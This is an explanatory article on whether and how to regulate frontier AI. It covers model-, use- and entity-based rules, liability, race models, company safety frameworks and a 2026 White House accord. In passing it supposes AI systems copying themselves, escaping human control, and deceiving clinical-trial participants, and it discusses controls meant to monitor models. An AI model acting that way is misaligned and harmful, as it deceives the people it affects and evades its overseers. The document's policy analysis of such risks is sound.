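# Should AI be regulated to prevent catastrophe, and should the rules cover models or their uses?

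## What is the argument about?

Frontier AI regulation is law that aims to stop the most capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. It became a political issue in 2023. Toner and Fist, policy researchers who ran workshops on it that summer, described the worry behind it. Scientists including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought that systems not far beyond the existing ones could help people mount cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or could copy themselves and do harm without human help. Three years later, the European Union, California and New York have laws on the subject. The US Congress has only draft bills, and the White House has executive orders and voluntary pledges.

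A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The British government defined it in almost the same words in 2023, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, answer a medical question and write a program. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

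Laws aimed at "frontier" models are awkward to draft because the frontier moves. Toner and Fist noticed that people use the word both for the most advanced models of the moment and for models above some fixed level of danger. The same models fit both meanings only for a while. A model that could help an amateur break into a power company's network can still do so three years later, when a dozen better models exist and nobody calls it frontier any more. Toner and Fist thought the first meaning more workable for regulators, because governments understand the abilities of the newest models least.

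Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. Laws set their own thresholds; the one in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, was mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Biased hiring software, deepfakes and job losses are also serious, but they mostly do not come from the most advanced models, and rules against catastrophe would do little about them.

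### Whether to regulate, and what to regulate

The debate is usually about two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether governments should impose binding rules against catastrophic risk at all. The second is whether such rules should apply to the model, the application or the company.

The slogan "regulate uses, not models" can come from someone who wants strict rules for AI in places such as banks and hospitals, or from someone who wants no new rules and considers existing laws against fraud and theft sufficient. The policy writer Dean Ball distinguished these positions in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. By his definitions, use-level regulation sets separate rules for AI in classrooms, police departments, insurance companies and so on, while conduct-level regulation prohibits acts such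 as fraud regardless of the technology used. Ball favoured conduct-level regulation and complained that critics kept mistaking it for use-level regulation.

### From training to use

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software. Sexton reports a similar real case. By May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were letting only selected organisations use their latest models, because the models were so effective at attacking and defending computer systems and the defenders needed time to patch.

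The developer first trains a network by feeding it huge quantities of text and code and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sexton compares measuring it to counting every movement of a bead on an abacus. The California and New York laws apply above 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

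Training produces the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, found that many of them blurred the line between model and system, and proposed a clearer one. They define a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, which is roughly a very large file of numbers plus the recipe for calculating with them. A model's capabilities are the things it can do when someone prompts and equips it well, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others release an open-weight model, meaning that they publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the model and the developer cannot recall it.

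A model is a file of numbers that can do nothing without a system around it. This system adds at least an interface for inputs and outputs, and often a set of tools. Google DeepMind built a system called Big Sleep by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues credit Big Sleep as the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Systems also get better when they run for longer and so use more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses after training, while answering or acting. A system that looks for flaws can then search more code and try more attacks.

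Three customers then buy access. A bank scans its payment software, a hospital scans the machines that hold its patient records, and a criminal using a plausible company name scans the bank's software and the hospital's machines. The model is the same in all three cases and the system is nearly the same, but the application and the user differ.

| Stage | In the example | Rules that can attach there |
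|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer runs a very large computation | Model-based, with training compute as the trigger |
| Model | Parameters that can find software flaws | Model-based, with capability as the trigger |
| System | The model with a debugger, a code browser and time to run | Partly model-based, partly use-based; often disputed |
| Application | Scanning one's own software, or someone else's | Use-based |
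| User | The bank, the hospital, the criminal | Use-based, plus ordinary criminal law |
| The company, at every stage | The developer's security, staffing and internal use of the model | Entity-based |

Model-based regulation applies because of a property of the model, such as its capabilities or training compute. The developer of the flaw-finder would have duties before the bank, the hospital or the criminal used it. Use-based regulation applies because of what someone does with an AI system, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis. It would cover the hospital and perhaps the firm that sold it the scanning product. Entity-based regulation applies because of a characteristic of the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research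 and development. They argue that some of the worst mistakes a developer can make, such as letting a foreign government steal a valuable training method or hiring a saboteur, don't involve any property of a model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also separate a rule's trigger, the fact that makes it apply, from its substance, the things it requires. The two can concern different things. For example, one very large training run could trigger a law that regulates the whole company, including how it vets its staff.

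Legal duties, and sometimes criminal guilt, depend on where the model ends and the system begins. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act gives different duties to the provider of a model, the provider of a system, and the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority. In the example, these would be the developer, a security firm that packages the flaw-finder, and the hospital. The security firm cannot do its part well unless the developer tells it where the model fails. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added to the system had led the model to produce the material.

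Governments could also step in at other points on the chain. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider duties for those who build unusually capable systems on top of other companies' models, and monitoring by the cloud companies whose machines run them. A sudden surge in inference compute used by an unknown customer might mean someone is hunting for flaws. The researchers concede that the legal, technical and commercial obstacles to monitoring cloud customers are large.

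### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Whatever a rule attaches to, it has to require something.

Disclosure is the lightest requirement. The developer must publish certain information or give it to a regulator, such as its test results or its safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Incident reporting goes a little further. If the criminal used the flaw-finder to shut down the hospital, the developer would have to tell the authorities once it found out. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act combine disclosure and incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts 27 AI laws across 14 states between 2023 and 2025, and gives these two as its examples of frontier-risk law.

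An outside audit lets someone independent check whether the developer's account is true. Six companies have told the White House they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. The hospital's patients had no say in the decision to sell the flaw-finder, yet they suffer some of the harm it causes. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Damages shift some of the loss back to the developer. The weight of liability depends on the size of the damages and the odds of having to pay them, so its place in this ranking is only rough. A duty of care that courts rarely enforce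 may burden a company less than a thorough audit.

Licensing forbids training or releasing a model until a government approves. The extreme version is nuclear power, where, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, each site needs its own operating licence, inspectors are always present and staff need security clearance. Senate negotiators had moved some way in this direction by September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports a draft that pairs a duty of care with a power to stop releases. Licensing also raises the strongest fears of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests rather than the public's. Goemans and colleagues warn that licences and other entry requirements may favour companies already in the market.

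A pause is stricter still, because it stops everyone from training models above a certain level for a period, regardless of any particular model's test results.

Most disputes are about one rung of this ladder. It isn't useful to describe someone who supports incident reporting but opposes licensing as simply for or against regulation. In 2023, Toner and Fist judged that the government could already write rules to give itself a clearer view of frontier models, for example through a register where developers would report training compute and test results. They thought licensing rules were not ready, because nobody had agreed on the tests and the agencies lacked staff who could run them. Ball and Ramakrishnan decline to choose among the stricter measures but say that some transparency requirement is warranted.

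### Who is on which side

People who take catastrophe most seriously tend to want rules on models, sometimes including government approval before release. In a 2024 post, Ball placed the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation in this group. Others, among whom Ball counted himself and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, doubt the danger or the regulators and would rely on existing law. WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes* notes that Colorado and the European Union sorted AI systems by level of risk, an approach that depends heavily on how a system is used. A newer idea is to regulate the companies themselves, which Ball had come to support by 2025.

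Party affiliation does not reliably predict positions on these questions. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a joint draft in the House that included three years of preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" within the Trump administration. The industry is also divided. Google and Microsoft had both published agendas for regulating frontier AI by late 2023, while LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, preferred to leave the matter to general law.

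### Timeline

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asks a US Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models.
- 13 June 2024: The European Union enacts the AI Act.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
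- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI, a step that Mondaq lists under federal deregulation.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs the first AI order of the new term, which Lattof (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, identifies as the origin of the administration's AI action plan.
- July 2025: The Senate strikes out a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as K-12 Dive reports.
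- 2 August 2025: EU rules for general-purpose models begin to apply, on the timetable in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order setting out a strategy to preempt state AI laws.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.
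- 5 May 2026: News breaks that Google, Microsoft and xAI will let federal officials evaluate models before release, as in the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order on advanced AI and security, which Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* contrasts with the administration's earlier laissez-faire approach.
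- 2 August 2026: The European Commission gains power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines.
- September 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House.
- November 2026: Democrats win the midterm elections and are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines.

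## Why might companies underspend on preventing a catastrophe?

The economic argument for regulation is that even a careful company can spend too little on preventing a catastrophe. A developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard compares its cost with the losses the company itself would suffer without it. That comparison leaves out nearly all the harm from a catastrophe, because it would fall on other people. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this externality the core policy problem of frontier AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

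### A company can only lose what it owns

Making the company pay for the harm remedies this only up to the amount the company can pay.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. A safeguard costing $2 billion would halve the chance. Assume also that the courts work perfectly, so the developer would lose everything after a catastrophe.

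| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss at a 0.1% chance | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by halving the chance | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $2 billion | $2 billion |

The safeguard would save society far more than it costs, but it would save the company less than it costs, so the company doesn't buy it. The company can lose only what it owns, which is one twentieth of the harm, so it gets only one twentieth of the benefit of preventing that harm. A company would have to be worth at least $4 trillion to buy the safeguard out of self-interest.

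Once a disaster bankrupts a company, further harm costs the company nothing. Its owners lose the same amount in a $600 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so the incentive to prevent harm is weakest for the worst outcomes. The figures are invented, and different ones can change the result. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, the safeguard would save the company an expected $2.5 billion, so the company would pay for it. The argument therefore implies that companies will spend too little on safety, though they may still spend a lot.

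Developers also don't capture all the benefits of their models, which gives them a reason to release too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when this offsets the incentive to release too early for a company without rivals. The company releases its model at the right time for society if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does, equals its customers' gain divided by its own profit. In the example, the company escapes paying $9.5 trillion and pays $0.5 trillion, so customers would have to gain $19 for every dollar of profit. A very useful technology might provide that much. But the condition concerns when to release a model, and a safeguard that leaves the model just as useful is worth buying however large the benefits are. To address the uncaptured benefits, Weil argues that governments should subsidise valuable AI work directly instead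 of letting developers leave the risks to others.

### Don't customers already punish unsafe companies?

Companies often have a commercial reason to prevent everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give a customer bad legal advice. Such errors hurt the agencies, so they pay for extra safety training. Competition generally pushes them to spend more on it than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still spend too little, because the fees it negotiates don't cover the full value of its safety work. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

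A company's reputational losses from a catastrophe have the same limit as damages. The $0.25 billion in the table already assumes that the company loses everything, including all its customers. Customers also can't punish failures until they see them, so they have no warning of a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller failures. Some customers want less safety. For example, a criminal looking for flaws in a bank's software would prefer a model that never refuses.

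The objection holds for safeguards that customers want for their own reasons. A bank wants an AI agent that stays within its instructions, and work on this probably also makes a loss of control less likely. But nobody has the same commercial reason to pay for protection against a customer who wants to build a weapon.

### The race

So far the company has been alone. Rivals make matters worse if being first is valuable and safety takes time.

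*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known model of this underspending. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses only its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

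A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team adds the same small amount of disaster risk in the cases it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

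*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With safety below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves it. More enmity lowers it too. A higher μ raises it, because when skill decides the race, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues give further formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a race with maximum enmity and μ = 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

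| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities raises the risk of catastrophe because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead over the second team is narrower.

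Neither effect always holds. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, more teams make the race safer. At μ = 10 and maximum enmity, the formulas give a 1.3% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

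The model has one round and one prize, and the teams never see each other's choices in time to react. It shows how a race could erode safety even if no team wants a disaster, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

### What newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The same logic could explain why executives who warn about AI and keep building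 it also ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals slow only part of the way, and that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human experts in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to making models more capable would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, with no limit on speed, would cut it only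 to about 54%.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the rivalry to produce that figure, so the model doesn't measure how strong the rivalry is. The model is more useful for separating two causes of the extra risk from racing. Each company ignores the danger it creates for the others, and each wants the prize for arriving first. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%. So even if every company fully counted the danger to its rivals, a good part of the race would remain.

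Racing isn't inevitable, though. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back without a government telling them to. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. This is a serious argument that self-interest can produce restraint, but the firms in the model care only about their own profits, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would find intolerable.

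Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually makes things worse, but they model a single round, in which news of a close rival is only a reason to cut corners. Over many rounds, such news also allows a firm to hold back for as long as its rival does. Companies developing one model after another look more like the repeated case, which favours openness about what they have built but not yet released.

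Competition can even make companies too slow to release a product. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms sometimes wait too long because each hopes that another will go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This happens when private testing is poor and the rivals' systems are alike. A strong first-mover advantage makes premature release more likely.

There is little evidence from real people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict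 their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Later analysis, covering 338 participants, found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to play safer when ahead, but this effect was weaker and depended on the statistical model used. Because the setback hit only the player who took the risk, the game tests competitive pressure but provides little evidence about shared catastrophes.

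### Adopting a risky technology slowly

The race models are about building AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast the rest of the economy should adopt it.

In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, though nobody knows at first whether it does. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back to the old technology. The damage grows with the new technology's power, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

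A sector should switch to AI once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster happening now, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the long-run loss from being stuck. Waiting lowers the chance of a disaster happening now. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows.

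Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years, but at 3.8% it should take almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows faster too, and a short delay gives up little when the gains will keep growing for decades. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

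Private firms adopt AI too early because they count only their own share of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the company might be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector, at the difference between the expected public and private damage. A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order. If separate taxes are impractical, the government can do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

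The 40 and 60 years are illustrations. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, which many people would dispute. Li Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), cites another economist, Joshua Gans, who finds that faster adoption is generally better if people learn by using a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that faster adoption can also be right if rules prevent misuse. Their model also omits some risks from frontier AI, because it assumes that a disaster only damages sectors that have adopted the technology. Slowing its use in hospitals and schools would do nothing about an AI model that someone steals from its developer, or that causes harm before anyone has sold it.

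### Could lawsuits do the job instead?

If the basic problem is that companies don't pay for the harm they cause, lawsuits are the most direct remedy, and they don't require officials to write technical rules in advance. The economist Gans finds that in many scenarios, holding companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand.

Weil's proposal, the most developed, has three parts. The first is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this with existing law on blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must point to a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, notes that "don't build it" doesn't count as one.

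Strict liability alone doesn't solve the bankruptcy problem, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. Companies would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have the money. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

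This could work in the earlier example if the company thought a near miss and a successful lawsuit were likely enough. After a near miss, a court would charge the company $10 billion for the risk it had run, or $5 billion if it had installed the safeguard. A company certain of facing such a case would buy the safeguard. If the safeguard doesn't make near misses less likely, the company will buy it only when it sees at least a 35% chance of a near miss followed by a successful lawsuit. Courts could raise the award to make up for how rarely near misses happen, but if one happened one time in a hundred, the award would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the company owns. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, and that companies might learn to prevent these smaller accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

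The law would have to change as well. American courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. In the clinical trial, punitive damages would be 200 times the actual harm. There is also no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less information.

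The last part of Weil's proposal is compulsory insurance, with the required cover growing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find affordable cover nor set aside enough of its investors' money could not release the model. This helps most when a company's leaders underrate the danger, because the insurer has its own money at stake. It is also close to licensing, with an insurer in place of the regulator, which Weil partly acknowledges by calling it a hybrid. Insurers have limited funds too, and Weil says no plausible policy could cover the largest harms.

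Victims may also struggle to prove that a company is liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that secrecy in AI development makes it difficult or impossible for outsiders to check whether a company's safety measures work. Voluntary standards may help victims, because American courts ask what would have been reasonable, and a published standard is evidence of that. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove causation. Weil illustrates this difficulty with an example in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI hurries in response and releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta responsible, so Weil thinks open-weight models may need direct regulation.

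In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, argues that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and telling anyone about them, because a company that investigates a danger creates evidence that victims can use against it. This problem arises under both strict liability and negligence, though Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that AI brings to others. Society currently relies on these same developers to find the risks. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that companies investigate.

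Most writers on the subject want both liability and regulation, but disagree about which should be the main tool. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give lawsuits a supporting role, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they obtain a certificate from a government-approved private body. That protection gives companies a reason to seek certification, but it also removes a deterrent, so the public would be relying heavily on the certifier.

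The case for combining liability and regulation is strongest where each makes up for a weakness in the other. Liability gives companies a reason to look for better safeguards than the rules require, and regulators find it hard to create that incentive. Compulsory testing and disclosure stop companies from benefiting by not looking for danger, and create records that injured people can use in court. Neither liability nor regulation can collect $10 trillion from a company worth $500 billion, so the rules have to prevent the largest harms.

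## Have voluntary commitments been enough?

If companies bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe, they will probably take some precautions, but fewer than the public would want. Their voluntary commitments are a rough test of that prediction, because each company decides what to promise and can usually change its promises later. The record so far fits the prediction. Developers have promised more than the law required, and a few good practices have spread within months, but developers have mostly kept control of the expensive decisions, such as when to stop.

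### What a safety framework contains

The main commitment is the safety framework. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. In December 2025, researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), looking at how each company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

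For the model in the earlier example, which is very good at finding flaws in software, a good framework would explain how the company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet. It would state the most risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity, and turn that into pairs of thresholds. For example, if tests show that the model can break into a well-defended network, then the safeguards must block 99 out of 100 attempts to use it that way. A company that can't reach that level of protection would stop developing or releasing the model until it can. The framework would also name the safeguards in advance, such as security against theft of the model, and identify who makes the decisions and who checks them.

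Stelling and colleagues turned this ideal into 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored every company on every criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| | Median score | Best score found anywhere, averaged over the criteria |
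|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks against a limit | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column describes a hypothetical company that matches the best of its peers on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices their peers already use.

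The absolute scores mean less, because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since airlines and nuclear plants had decades of accidents to learn from.

The specific gaps are more worrying than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and their plans for preventing a loss of control mainly described research they hoped to do. On the biggest decisions, such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", and left it unclear who had the final say. Seven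 of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

### Have companies gone back on their word?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading companies have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. ARI's other publications suggest that it means Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

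This is a serious charge, but ARI gives no examples. A company might have broken a promise, rewritten it before it came due, or read it in a way that critics dispute. These are different things, and some may not be failings. Without specific cases, nobody can compare the old wording with the new or weigh the company's explanation, so the charge alone shouldn't count for much.

SaferAI's study gives it some independent support. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had made some commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. They also found that several companies judge their own risks relative to their competitors' models. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still follow their frameworks.

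Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks. The early thresholds were partly guesswork, and a company that learns a test is useless should drop it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes allowing revisions within minimum standards that a regulator would set and regularly update. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but never enough to reduce the public's margin of safety.

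California can already fine large AI developers for breaking some of their promises. SB 53 requires them to publish a framework and sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as one. These fines also give companies a reason to promise less, since a company that has said only that it "may consider" a pause has very little to violate. The EU partly addresses this problem by requiring developers that sign its code of practice to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria.

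### The White House Accord

The most prominent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House lists as SpaceX.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

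- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

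This is a surprisingly close match for the gaps that SaferAI found. The typical company fell furthest behind the industry's best practice on governance, and three of the four layers concern governance. But the signatories didn't agree on how much risk is too much, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Semafor and Politico reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of those companies, came up with the idea and circulated the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft's leadership and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Mistral and DeepSeek, both on Sexton's list of frontier developers, didn't sign either.

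Even people who welcomed the accord disagree about whether it is enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as all that was needed, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The accord's text is consistent with both views, since it mentions that laws might eventually make sense.

In October the administration's AI task force told the companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord itself had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published the first dates. Stan lists them:

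| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Bring in an auditor from outside |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

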